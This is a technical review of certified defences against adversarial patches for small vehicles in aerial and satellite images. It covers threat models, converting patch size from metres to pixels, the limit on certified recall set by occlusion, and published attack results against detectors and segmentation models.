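# Certified robustness to adversarial patches for small targets in aerial and satellite images

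## Detectors, adversarial patches and what a certificate promises

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose content an attacker chooses so that a computer-vision model makes a mistake. It is usually a printed pattern placed in the scene. In a hiding attack, for example, a patch on a car's roof can make software that counts vehicles in aerial photographs miss the car. Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that patches of a stated number, size and shape, in a stated set of places, cannot cause the mistake on a given image. Most work on such proofs uses ground-level photographs, where the object often fills much of the picture. Proofs that work well on street scenes can weaken or fail on satellite images, where a car may be only 15 pixels long.

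### Boxes, scores and pixels on the ground

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022), the main certified defence for detectors, describes each box by the four coordinates of its edges, a class label such as "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The user sets a confidence threshold, and the detector drops every box below it. To hide a car, an attacker therefore only has to push its confidence below the threshold.

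To score a detector, people first draw the correct boxes by hand. A predicted box is a true positive (TP) if its label matches that of a hand-drawn box and the two overlap enough. Any other predicted box is a false positive (FP), and a labelled object that no correct box covers is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose an image contains 100 cars and the detector returns 90 boxes, 80 of them correct. Precision is 80/90, or 0.89, and recall is 80/100, or 0.80. A hiding attack adds false negatives, so it lowers recall.

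"Overlap enough" usually refers to intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. A common requirement is an IoU above 0.5. Certified defences for detectors tend to use a looser measure, intersection over area (IoA), which divides the shared area by the area of one box alone. When that box is the hand-drawn one, IoA is the share of the object that the prediction covers. If a car of 15 by 6 pixels lies entirely inside a predicted box of 30 by 12, the IoU is 90/360, or 0.25, which counts as a miss, but the IoA is 1. Xiang and colleagues chose IoA because they aim to stop objects from vanishing, and a loose box around a car still reveals it.

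The number of pixels a car covers depends on the ground sample distance, which is the nominal side length of a square pixel in ground units (*6. Resolution*, from a Penn State mapping course). *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of satellite images with a ground sample distance of 0.3 m and over a million labelled objects. Cars in these images measure roughly 13 by 7 pixels and have few meaningful features for a detector to use, according to *A Comparison of Super-Resolution and Nearest Neighbors Interpolation Applied to Object Detection* (2019).

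The example from here on is a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, which covers 15 × 6 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel and 45 × 18 pixels at 0.1 m per pixel. At 0.3 m, the car is "tiny" as defined in *Scale-Aware Relay and Scale-Adaptive Loss for Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2025), which uses the term for objects under 16 × 16 pixels. Even at 0.1 m, it is "small" by the standard of COCO, a widely used dataset of everyday photographs, which applies that label to objects with an area under 32 × 32 pixels.

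### What the attacker may do

The car's patch comes from an experiment in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), which placed a printed pattern of about 1.19 by 0.84 m, the size of an A0 poster, on a car roof. The pattern covers about 4 by 3 pixels at the coarser image resolution and 12 by 8 at the finer one.

A proof needs an exact statement of what such an attacker can change. The usual one gives the attacker every pixel inside the patch and none outside it:

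x′ = x·r + x″·(1 − r)

Here x is the clean image and x′ is the attacked one. The mask r has the same width and height as the image and is 0 at every pixel inside the patch and 1 everywhere else. The attacker supplies x″, an image with arbitrary pixel values, and the dots mean pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The attacked image x′ therefore equals x outside the patch and x″ inside it.

The threat model is the set of masks r that the attacker may choose from, usually written R. It fixes the number, size, shape and allowed positions of the patches. The attacker may change the pixels inside a patch by any amount. Much other research on adversarial attacks instead assumes that the attacker alters every pixel in the image by a small amount. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, point out that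 doing this physically would mean altering everything in the camera's field of view.

In one respect, the patch model gives the attacker too much freedom. Woo and Lee had to penalise unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and their pattern had to survive changes of scale, rotation and lighting. The formula includes none of these limits, so a certificate covers every printable patch of the stated size and many unprintable ones. A car that fails certification might therefore still be safe from any patch that can be printed.

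The number of patches a certificate covers is easy to overlook. Besides the roof patch, Woo and Lee tested three strips, each about 3.2 m by 0.2 m, laid around the car in the shape of a Π without touching it. A certificate against one roof-sized patch does not cover that attack.

Location matters as much. Xiang and colleagues sort patches into three groups:

- an over-patch has at least one pixel inside the object's box;
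- a far-patch is separated from the object by more than a tenth of the image's height and width;
- a close-patch is anything in between.

In an image 800 pixels wide at 0.3 m per pixel, a tenth of the width is 24 m, so a pattern on a neighbouring car's roof would normally be a close-patch. The roof patch in the running example is an over-patch, the hardest case for the defender. Xiang and colleagues found that certifying an object against patches at every location gave the same figures as certifying it against over-patches alone.

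### Testing a defence and proving one

Most defences are empirical, meaning that their developers attack them with the patches they know how to make and report how much the defence helped. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) did this for aerial car detection. They trained a detector on images with the background blacked out and patches of random pixels pasted onto the cars. They then tested it with roof patches that an attacker ignorant of the defence could have made, and with roof patches optimised directly against the defended model. The detector's confidence in the attacked cars was up to 0.32 higher than under competing defences.

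That is good evidence about the patches they made, but a better optimiser or a different attack objective might find more effective ones, and past results give some reason to worry. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 11 defences using 13 patch attacks and 11 detectors. They found that adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, can substantially bypass existing defences.

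A certificate covers all allowed attacks rather than a sample of them. For a detector, it guarantees that for every x′ the formula allows with a mask from R, the output contains a box with the right label whose IoA with the labelled object exceeds a threshold T. An attacker who has the code and the model's weights gains nothing against an object certified in this way, because the proof covers every choice of x″, including any pattern the attacker computes.

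Testing could not check every patch that a certificate covers. The roof patch at 0.3 m per pixel has only 12 pixels, but with three colour channels of eight bits each, there are 2²⁸⁸ ways to fill them, about 5 × 10⁸⁶. If the patch lies parallel to the car and moves in whole pixels, only 144 positions touch the car's box. A certification procedure can therefore check positions one at a time, but it has to handle all possible contents together, typically by blanking out the region so that the attacker's pixels don't affect the calculation.

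A failed certification does not show that an attack exists. Nakagawa and colleagues show how a proof can fail without one for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. The verifier searches the images a patch could produce for the one that most favours a wrong label over the right one. If the right label still wins there, the classifier is safe. An exact search is too slow for large networks, so they use a larger set of images that is easier to search. A proof over the larger set also holds for the smaller one, but a failure may come from an image that no patch could produce. On images of digits, their method verified 91% of the samples for an adversarially trained network, while earlier methods verified at most 70%. Part of the shortfall in any certified figure may therefore come from the proof technique, and it is usually hard to know how much.

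### Certified recall

The standard summary metric is certified recall, the share of all labelled objects for which the certificate holds. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025), which certifies classifiers that give an image several labels at once, defines it as ordinary recall calculated with the fewest true positives and the most false negatives that any permitted attack could leave. Recall on the same images under an attack from the threat model can be higher than certified recall, but not lower.

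Certified recall is always relative to a particular R. The certification procedure takes the set of masks as an input and has to succeed for every mask, so adding larger patches or more locations can only remove objects from the certified list. Xiang and colleagues state that certification against an unknown or unbounded attacker is impossible. Their defence does not need the patch's size or position as input when it runs, which is convenient in deployment but easily mistaken for a guarantee against patches of any size.

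The results on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, show how much R matters. With the same detector, the same photographs and a square patch covering 1% of the image, certified recall was 68.0% against far-patches, 55.2% against close-patches and 22.5% against over-patches. These figures also depend on the detector's confidence threshold and on T. The threshold was set so that the detector found 80% of objects when there was no attack, and certified recall rises and falls with this clean recall. T was 0, so a detection that covered any part of the object, however small, counted as finding it.

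The procedure needs hand-drawn boxes and clean images, so it normally runs on a test set before deployment. An image that arrives later has no labels and may already carry a patch. Some earlier classifier certificates mask (blank out) parts of the image and check that the predictions agree. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that these certificates cannot be issued for an image once a patch has changed the model's prediction. One of the masks covers the patch and the model then predicts the true label, so the predictions no longer agree. Their own method avoids this by varying the number of masks, and certifies 35.1% of attacked images on the ImageNet benchmark for patches 16 pixels wide. For a detector with a conventional certificate, certified recall describes the test set and applies to new scenes only as far as they resemble it.

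### The right answer or an alarm

Certificates differ in what they guarantee as well as in the attackers they cover. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds for classifiers. Under certified recovery, the defended model returns the same label for every permitted x′ as for the clean image. Under certified detection, the label may change, but the system raises a warning whenever it does. The second name can be confusing in this field because it refers to detecting the attack rather than an object. A claim of "certified detection" for an aerial vehicle detector could mean that it is guaranteed to find the car, or only that it is guaranteed either to find the car or to raise a warning.

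*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) offers the weaker guarantee that the system will either detect part of a certified object or issue an alert. ObjectSeeker has no alert and must produce the box. Alerts are often easier to guarantee. *PatchGuard++* (2021) adopts them to narrow the gap between provable accuracy and the accuracy of undefended classifiers, and gives the example of an autonomous car that hands control back to its driver. For detectors, however, the later method performs better. Xiang and colleagues measured a certified recall of 22.5% for ObjectSeeker and 10.4% for DetectorGuard on the same VOC photographs and over-patches.

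An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it. An analyst can re-examine a flagged image, but an unattended traffic count has nobody to respond. False alarms add to the analyst's work. DetectorGuard raised them on between 1.4% and 5.2% of clean images, depending on the dataset and the underlying detector. An attacker might also set off alarms deliberately, since a guarantee that harmful patches trigger a warning does not stop harmless ones from doing so. CrossCert addresses this for classifiers with a stricter certificate, which guarantees the correct label without a warning. It holds for up to 44.68% of ImageNet images.

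### Why small targets seen from above are hard

*TOGBench* (2026) draws 500 aerial scenes from a collection called AI-TOD-v2. The images are 800 × 800 pixels, and the median object is about 12 pixels on a side. In such an image at 0.3 m per pixel, the roof patch on the example car takes up about one fifty-thousandth of the frame and about an eighth of the car. Threat models for ground-level photographs usually state patch size as a share of the frame, which is a poor fit for this attack. A patch covering 1% of the image would be 80 pixels square and could cover the car and its neighbours. Even a patch of the true size removes a large part of an object that had few pixels to begin with, and a certificate can rely only on the pixels that remain.

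## Sizing the attacker and finding the limit that occlusion sets

Certificates are stated in pixels, so certifying a vehicle detector against a printed patch starts with converting the patch's size from metres to pixels. Several steps between the printer and the detector make the patch larger in pixels than dividing its size by the ground sample distance suggests.

### From metres to pixels

Dividing a length on the ground by the ground sample distance, g, gives the length in pixels. The poster on the example car has an area of 1.0 m² and the car has an area of 8.1 m², so the poster takes up about 12% of the car at any resolution. At 0.3 m per pixel, the car has an area of 90 pixels and the poster has an area of 11. At 0.1 m per pixel, the areas are 810 and 100 pixels. In an image 1024 pixels square, the poster takes up about 0.001% of the frame at the coarser resolution and 0.01% at the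 finer one.

If only the flying height is known, g is the distance to the ground divided by the camera's focal length in pixels. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) simulates a drone camera with a focal length of about 711 pixels. Looking straight down, that camera gives 0.1 m per pixel from 71 m up and 0.3 m from 213 m. If the height varies and one patch size must serve for all images, the smallest g is the safe choice, because the patch covers the most pixels at that g.

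Division gives an area, but a certificate needs the set of pixels that the patch can touch. At 0.3 m per pixel the poster measures about 4.0 by 2.8 pixels, and its edges rarely line up with the pixel grid. A patch s metres long can touch up to

⌈s/g⌉ + 1

pixels along that side, where the brackets mean rounding up. The poster can therefore touch 5 by 4 pixels, or 22% of the car. At 0.1 m per pixel it can touch 13 by 10, or 16%. Thin patches grow the most. Each of the 3.2 by 0.2 m strips that Woo and Lee laid around their cars has the area of 7 pixels at 0.3 m but can touch 24.

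Some verification methods account for partly covered pixels. *OccRob* (2023), which verifies image classifiers against rectangular covers, allows fractional positions and assigns each pixel a factor based on how much of it is hidden. By contrast, the mask r in the patch formula contains only zeros and ones, so a pixel that the poster covers by a tenth must count as wholly under the attacker's control. This overestimates what the attacker controls, so the proof remains valid.

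Cars also park at odd angles. As Xiang and colleagues point out, a certificate for a rectangle holds for any shape that fits inside it. The poster's diagonal is 1.46 m, or just under 5 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel, so a certificate for a square of 6 by 6 pixels covers the poster at any angle and offset. The figures below are for a car and poster parallel to the image edges.

### What "1% of the image" means from above

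The 1% patch in Xiang and colleagues' tests can be far larger than a car in an aerial image, although *Robustness Out of the Box* (2020) describes anything below that size as small. In a frame of 1024 by 1024 pixels, 1% is about 10,500 pixels, or a square 102 pixels wide. At 0.3 m per pixel, this square is 31 m wide and covers some 940 m², the area of 116 of the example cars. At 0.1 m per pixel, it is still 10 m wide, more than twice the length of the car.

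A patch that size can hide the car completely. Xiang and colleagues exclude such patches from their threat model because nobody can detect an invisible object, and they call defending against them "meaningless". A certified recall of zero against 1% over-patches would therefore not measure a detector's resistance to posters. Results for 1% far-patches can still be informative, although those patches are far larger than most attackers would use.

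The poster fills 1% of an image only if the image shows 100 m² of ground. A square of that area is 10 m wide, or 33 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel and 100 pixels at 0.1 m. Cropping also changes the percentage. If software cuts the 1024-pixel frame into four equal parts, a "1% patch" in one part covers a quarter of the ground it would cover in the full frame.

Attack research can suffer from the same mismatch. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, optimised a patch of 160 by 160 pixels on satellite images with a ground sample distance of 0.3 m. At that scale the patch would be 48 m wide and cover 2,304 m². They printed it on paper 4 feet (1.2 m) wide, about 40 times smaller in each direction. In a digital check, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect on the image they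 show. A digital result for a 48 m patch is therefore weak evidence of how a print small enough to fit on a roof would perform.

### The finest pattern a camera can record

Each image pixel records roughly the average colour of the ground it covers, so fine print on a poster disappears with height. Shrestha and colleagues put the limit as

ρ = Rg/s

where R is the number of cells, called texels, across the digital design and s is the width of the print in metres. The result ρ is the number of texels that fall within one image pixel along one side. Their design is 256 texels wide, printed 2.0 m wide and seen at 0.056 m per pixel, which gives ρ = 7.17. Each pixel thus blends a block of about 7 by 7 texels, and the whole print appears 36 pixels wide. They blur the design by a matching amount during optimisation, so that the attack cannot depend on detail the camera would lose.

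Woo and Lee designed their roof patch at 200 by 160 texels. Along its longer side, ρ is about 50 at 0.3 m per pixel and 17 at 0.1 m per pixel. The patch's 32,000 texels are reduced to the equivalent of 11 pixels at the coarser resolution and 100 at the finer one.

Optimised patterns do seem to weaken as this happens. Shrestha and colleagues tested a patch in simulation against SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. Seen from almost directly above, the attack succeeded on 47 of 68 vehicle views from heights of 19 to 30 m and on 2 of 55 from 50 to 63 m. With their camera, the ground sample distance is below 0.1 m even at 63 m. The test used only three vehicles, however, and a patch optimised for greater heights might have remained effective higher up. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found a similar decline with printed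 patches on cut-outs of people as the camera moved away. The cut-outs also became harder to detect with a random patch or no patch, so distance weakens the detector as well as the attack.

The sampling limit does not strengthen a certificate, because the patch formula already allows every pixel inside the patch to take any value. The limit is useful for judging which attacks are realistic, but it does not stop an attacker who uses a plain colour.

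### How processing enlarges the patch

Detectors rarely receive pixels exactly as the camera recorded them. Software may rotate the image to match a map, resize it and compress it, and each step can spread the patch's effect to pixels outside the poster.

Resampling computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones. If the filter uses t pixels along each axis, a patch n pixels wide can influence an area n + t − 1 pixels wide at an unchanged scale, or k times as wide if the software also enlarges the image k times. The common bicubic filter uses 4 by 4 pixels, so the poster's 5 by 4 pixels can influence an area of 8 by 7. At 0.3 m per pixel, that area is taller than the car and can include 48 of the car's 90 pixels.

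JPEG compression can spread the patch further. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into 64 coefficients that each describe a pattern across the whole block, and rounds them. Changing one pixel can change how any of the coefficients round, and so alter every pixel in the decoded block. A patch of 4 by 3 pixels can sit on the corner where four blocks meet, and those blocks span 16 by 16 pixels, which is large enough to contain the 15 by 6 car. Many JPEG files also store colour at half the resolution of brightness, so each colour block covers 16 by 16 pixels and four of them cover 32 by 32.

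The table gives the largest region that the poster can influence and the largest share of the car that can fall inside it. Each of the last two rows applies one process to the worst-alignment region, and the JPEG row leaves out the coarser colour blocks.

| | 0.3 m per pixel | 0.1 m per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 15 × 6 | 45 × 18 |
| Poster, rounded to whole pixels | 4 × 3 (13% of the car) | 12 × 8 (12%) |
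| Poster, worst alignment with the grid | 5 × 4 (22%) | 13 × 10 (16%) |
| After bicubic resampling | 8 × 7 (53%) | 16 × 13 (26%) |
| After JPEG compression | 16 × 16 (100%) | 24 × 24 (53%) |

The certified region has to grow to cover every pixel that the poster changes in the processed image. If the mask marks only the poster's own pixels, the processed image also differs from the clean one outside the mask, so the formula no longer describes the attack and the proof does not apply.

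The same arithmetic helps in judging someone else's claim. A certificate for a region p pixels wide covers printed patches up to

s = (p − t)g

metres wide, with t = 1 if there is no resampling. A certified width of 8 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel, with a bicubic filter, covers 1.2 m and so just includes the poster. A certified width of 4 pixels looks like a match for the poster but covers only 0.9 m without resampling, and nothing at all with the bicubic filter.

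Enlarging the mask overstates what the attacker can do. Pixels at the edge of the filter's reach change only slightly, and JPEG changes pixels outside the poster only through rounding, which has little effect at high quality settings. The mask nevertheless counts all these pixels as arbitrarily changed. With JPEG at 0.3 m per pixel, the enlarged mask can cover the whole car, leaving none of the car's pixels for certification. A tighter proof would have to combine arbitrary changes inside the poster with small, bounded changes around it. A simpler remedy is to store the images without lossy compression and resample them at most once.

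### The occlusion ceiling

An attacker may not need an optimised pattern. A sheet of road-grey paper hides part of the car and has no fine detail to be lost when the image is taken from higher up. The patch formula permits both this sheet and a copy of the tarmac beside the car. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes uniform occlusion, in which all covered pixels share one value, from non-uniform occlusion, in which each can vary independently. The plain sheet is a uniform occlusion, and a certificate against arbitrary patches has to include it.

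Such covers can seriously impair a model's performance. According to *Robustness Out of the Box*, the first work on adversarial patches fooled networks with single-colour patches at random positions. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, even a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's accuracy score by nearly two-thirds.

This sets an upper bound on certified recall. To prove this, let the labelled objects be numbered from 1 to N, and let cᵢ be 1 if the certificate holds for object i and 0 otherwise. Let U be a set of neutral covers, such as a few shades of grey. Let dᵢ(r, u) be 1 if the detector still finds object i when cover u fills the mask r, and 0 otherwise.

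If cᵢ is 1, the detector finds the object under every attack that the threat model allows. Every neutral cover is one of those attacks, so dᵢ(r, u) must be 1 for every r in R and every u in U. Therefore

cᵢ ≤ min dᵢ(r, u)

where the minimum runs over all the masks and covers. Averaging both sides over the N objects gives

certified recall ≤ (1/N) Σ min dᵢ(r, u)

The right-hand side is the occlusion ceiling, the recall that remains when a neutral cover is placed at the worst position on each object. The attacker may also leave the image unchanged, so a car that the detector misses without a patch also counts as a miss.

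Suppose a detector finds 85 of 100 cars, but for 30 of those 85, a grey sheet in at least one position makes it fail. No proof technique can certify more than the remaining 55 cars for that detector. If a method certifies 40, the other 15 are a mixture of cars that an optimised pattern could hide, which no proof can certify, and safe cars that a better proof could certify.

The bound applies only to the system that produced the detections, including any defence built into it. A detector trained on partly covered cars might find more of them and so have a higher ceiling. A defence that runs the detector on several masked copies of an image might also detect a covered car that a single pass would miss. The ceiling measured on an undefended detector is therefore a good early estimate of what defences built around it can achieve, but to get a strict limit, the ceiling must be measured again on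 the finished system.

### When a hidden car and a painted car look the same

Better training can increase the robustness that can be certified, but only up to a limit set by occlusion. If an attacker covers the whole car and any shadow it casts with a sheet painted to match the road, the image is identical to one of the empty road. A detector guaranteed to find the hidden car would therefore also report a car on the empty road. An alarm would not help, because it would also go off on the image of the empty road.

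A patch over half the car creates a subtler conflict. Suppose a permitted patch can cover either half of the car, and there are two photographs of the same stretch of road, one with the car and one without. In the first, the attacker covers the right half of the car with a picture of the road. In the second, the attacker paints the left half of the car onto the empty road. Both attacks produce an identical image of half a car beside bare tarmac, so the detector must give the same output for both. If it is guaranteed to find the real car in the first photograph, it must also report a car in the second, where the road is empty apart from the painted half.

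Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, prove a general version for classifiers with two classes. They draw a graph in which each labelled input is a point, and they join two points from different classes if an attacker could turn both inputs into the same one. For joined inputs u and v, let q_u and q_v be the lowest probabilities that the classifier gives to their correct classes under attack. Neither can exceed the probability that the classifier gives to that class on the shared input, and the two class probabilities there add up to 1. It follows that

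q_u + q_v ≤ 1

so the classifier cannot be certain of the right answer for both. The proof works for any rule about what the attacker can change, which includes patches. It applies to a detector if the question is simply whether there is a car at a given spot.

Half of the example car measures 2.25 by 1.8 m, about four times the area of the poster. Two posters would leave three-quarters of the car visible, so the argument does not apply to the poster as printed. It applies to the enlarged regions because two regions of 8 by 7 pixels can together cover the car, which is 15 by 6 pixels. A detector certified at 0.3 m per pixel with an allowance for bicubic resampling may therefore have to report half a car painted on an empty road.

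There are ways around the conflict. A real car often casts a shadow outside its outline, so the two photographs would differ there as well. Unless the patches also covered the shadow, a detector that uses shadows could tell the scenes apart. A system that is allowed to raise an alarm can instead flag the half-car image as suspicious in both cases. It then keeps the weaker guarantee that it will either find the car or give a warning.

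The argument does not lower certified recall either, since a certificate against hiding attacks does not cover false positives. Precision can drop under attack, however, because the detector may report painted cars as real ones.

### Measuring the ceiling before choosing a defence

Measuring the ceiling that occlusion sets requires only a detector, some labelled images and a way to paste rectangles onto them. Measuring it early is useful because a low ceiling can rule out a project before anyone builds a certificate.

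1. Set the largest patch in metres, the number of patches and their permitted positions, and record the ground sample distance of the images.
2. Convert the patch to pixels with an allowance for alignment. Paste the cover onto the image as captured, and then apply the same resampling and compression as the deployed system.
3. Use several neutral covers, such as the median colour of the nearby road, a copy of the road surface and the colour that a masking defence would use.
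4. For each car, try every position where the cover touches its box. Count the car as found only if the detector finds it every time, including once with no cover.
5. Divide the number of cars found by the number labelled, and report the result beside the ordinary recall for each size of car and each ground sample distance.

The ceiling must be calculated with the same confidence threshold and the same rule for a correct detection as the planned certificate. A ceiling that requires an IoU above 0.5 does not limit a certificate that accepts any overlap, because detections that fail the stricter rule may pass the looser one.

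Testing with a cover of only one colour can make a model look safer than it is, because some covers make a vehicle easier to find. When Shrestha and colleagues placed a grey square on the roof of a simulated box truck, the overlap between SegFormer-B0's predicted region and the true one rose in 96% of the views they scored. The model had tended to miss much of the truck's featureless body, and the square gave it something to recognise.

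At 0.3 m per pixel, the 5 by 4 cover can touch the car's box in 171 positions, so testing three colours takes 513 detector runs per car. At 0.1 m, the 13 by 10 cover has 1,539 positions, which takes 4,617 runs. Testing every second position is a reasonable way to reduce the number of runs. Skipping covers can raise the measured ceiling on certified recall but never lower it, so the ceiling is still valid, though it may be looser. An exhaustive answer would be much harder to get. *OccRob* proves that verifying a classifier built from ReLU units, a standard component of neural networks, is NP-complete even for covers of a single colour, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

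Covering every car in an image at once would save more time, but it would simulate an attacker with many patches. The detector might miss a car because its neighbour was covered, so the result would not be a valid upper bound for a certificate against one patch.

It also helps to repeat the test at the detector's input, with a cover the size of the enlarged region. This usually gives a lower ceiling, which is the closer limit for a certificate that assumes the attacker controls the whole region. If recall stays high under the real poster but falls sharply under the enlarged cover, lossless storage or a narrower resampling filter may help more than a new defence. If recall falls sharply under both, the options are finer imagery, a detector trained on partly covered cars, or a smaller patch in the threat model.

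## What patch attacks on aerial detectors have achieved

Researchers have often hidden cars and aircraft from detectors by digitally adding patches to overhead images. They have tested far fewer printed patches, and those results conflict. Much of the disagreement is about how adversarial patches compare with a size-matched control, which is an unoptimised cover of the same size. If a random pattern hides a car nearly as well as the optimised one, most of the effect comes from covering the roof rather than from the optimisation.

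### Patches pasted into images

Most of these experiments measure average precision (AP). Lowering a detector's confidence threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision, and AP averages the precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 100%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the object classes.

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, optimised patches to hide aircraft from YOLOv2, an early member of a widely used family of fast detectors. They counted whatever YOLOv2 found without a patch as the correct answer, so AP without a patch was 100% by definition. A patch covering 4% of the aircraft's box, a fifth of its width and a fifth of its height, cut AP to 5.6%. Random noise of the same size cut it to 52.3%. With patches half as wide, AP was 37.8% for the optimised pattern and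 94.0% for noise. The pattern therefore accounted for about half of the larger patch's effect and nine-tenths of the smaller one's. The roof poster covers 12% of the example car, a larger share than either patch covers of the aircraft's box, so hiding part of the car from view might be expected to matter a good deal there.

Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, attacked ten aircraft detectors, each with a patch optimised against that same detector. Average precision (AP) fell to 6.3% for YOLOv2, compared with 94.2% under random noise. For a detector built on Swin Transformer, a newer type of network, it fell only to 73.6%, compared with 89.1% under noise. Patches were also much less effective when transferred between some detectors. The YOLOv2 patch left the Swin detector's AP at 86.0%, only three points below the noise result.

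Woo and Lee report the most detailed digital results for cars. They trained YOLOv3 on overhead images of cars, then attacked it. The optimised roof patch cut mAP from 56.2% to 6.0%, but a random pattern in the same place alone cut it to 20.0%. The table gives AP for the aircraft and mAP for the cars, and also includes patches beside or around the target.

| Study | Target and placement | No patch | Random control | Optimised patch |
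|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues | Aircraft, on top, 4% of box | 100% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Adhikari and colleagues | Aircraft, on top, 1% of box | 100% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Adhikari and colleagues | Aircraft, alongside | 100% | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| Lian and colleagues | Aircraft, on top, YOLOv2 | 100% | 94.2% | 6.3% |
| Lian and colleagues | Aircraft, on top, Swin | 100% | 89.1% | 73.6% |
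| Woo and Lee | Car, roof | 56.2% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Woo and Lee | Car, three surrounding strips | 56.2% | 27.3% | 7.5% |
| Woo and Lee | Car, two side strips | 56.2% | 39.7% | 10.9% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns, rather than covering or placement, cause most of the drop. This fits poorly with their mAP figures for the roof patch, where the random pattern accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. Their second measure supports the conclusion better. It tracks objectness, YOLOv3's score for how likely a box is to contain any object. The optimised roof patch lowered objectness by 73% on average, and the random pattern by 29%. The two measures can diverge because a small drop in confidence is enough for the detector to miss a car it barely recognised.

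Whether simulating rain, fog and snow during optimisation helps the attacker also depends on the measure. Woo and Lee report that it does not, since the resulting patches lowered objectness less. Yet mAP was lower with those patches in all six comparisons. For the roof patch on ordinary images, it was 4.1% with weather simulation and 6.0% without.

### Patches around the target

A patch can impair detection without touching the car. Optimised strips on three sides of the car left mAP almost as low as the roof patch did, and they reduced objectness by 86%, more than the roof patch did. Random strips in the same places more than halved mAP even though they left the car uncovered. Woo and Lee suggest that the detector relies on the car's surroundings, such as shadows, road texture and the contrast between car and background. If so, a control measures the effect of putting anything of that size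 there, which includes more than the effect of covering the object.

In the 2022 benchmark, Lian and colleagues also placed patches outside the aircraft, and AP fell to between 20.7% and 64.5% when each detector faced its own patch. They left out a noise control because nothing covered the targets, but the random strips around cars show that this reasoning can fail. The noise patch that Adhikari and colleagues put beside an aircraft lowered AP by only one point, however, so the missing control may matter little for aircraft.

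In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended background placement with a patch that surrounds the aircraft like a mat on which it is parked. They optimised only the pixels outside the aircraft's outline. This avoids a difficulty with small targets, where a camera barely resolves a small patch and a large one hides much of the object. They report that in physical tests with scale models, the detector missed aircraft on these mats but still found unmodified aircraft.

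A mat is awkward to certify against because the smallest rectangle that contains it also contains the whole aircraft. The threat model would therefore need masks with a hole in the shape of the target. If the example car stood on such a mat at 0.3 m per pixel, the attacker would control none of the car's 90 pixels in the original image, but after bicubic resampling at most 36 of them would be unaffected by the mat.

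### Detectors compared with segmentation models

In the best-controlled study, from September 2026, Shrestha and colleagues placed a 2.0 m square decal on vehicles in a simulated city. They tested it on 2,534 views of a box truck and two pickups, none of which they had used to optimise the pattern. The views came from heights of 19 to 63 m and angles up to 70° from the vertical. An attack succeeded if the model detected the vehicle without the decal but not with it. The control was an ordinary printed design of the same size, and the net success rate is the attack's success rate minus the control's.

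The attack had very little effect on four detectors. The table gives results for the stronger of two versions of the decal, which differed only in the colours the optimiser could use.

| Detector | Optimised decal | Control | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.063 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| RetinaNet | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| FCOS | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.019 |

Between a third and three-quarters of the raw success therefore came from the presence of a decal. For the version limited to printable colours, the share reached nine-tenths against FCOS. Shrestha and colleagues optimised the decals against RetinaNet, so lack of access to that detector does not explain the low success rate against it. In the successful examples they show, the detector's confidence fell to between 0.42 and 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5, so a slightly lower threshold would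 have kept those detections.

Results varied much more across segmentation models. With the printer's colours, net success was 0.596 against DeepLabv3-R101, 0.127 against SegFormer-B0 and 0.017 against SegFormer-B2. The highest figure overstates the attack's strength, because DeepLabv3-R101 located only 27% of the vehicles even without a decal. The unoptimised design alone made CLIPSeg, which takes a text description of what to look for, miss about a third of the vehicles. A high success rate against a segmentation model is therefore poor evidence of how well the attack would work against a detector, and it may not even carry over to another segmentation model.

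Stronger attacks on detectors may be possible, because the low success rates came from a single decal that had to work against a segmentation model and a detector at once, with a limited set of colours, on every vehicle and from every angle. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much universality weakens a patch, using SegFormer-B0 and 24 views from directly overhead. With no limits on colour, a universal patch succeeded on 58% of the views and removed 6.5% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal from the model's prediction. Patches optimised for each view separately succeeded on every view and removed 47.0%.

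That gap matters for certification because the formal definition of a patch attack lets the attacker choose the pixels after seeing the image. A certificate therefore has to hold even against patches made for a single view. Someone who tapes a poster to a roof cannot know the exact frame a camera will record, so that attack is closer to the universal case, in which one patch has to work across many images.

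An attack can also fail because the patch was poorly optimised. The same team's first direct attack on the segmentation model UPerNet-Swin-T succeeded on 0.5% of vehicles, against 0.3% for the control. That result alone would have suggested that the architecture was immune. After they changed how they optimised the patch, the success rate rose to 5.9%.

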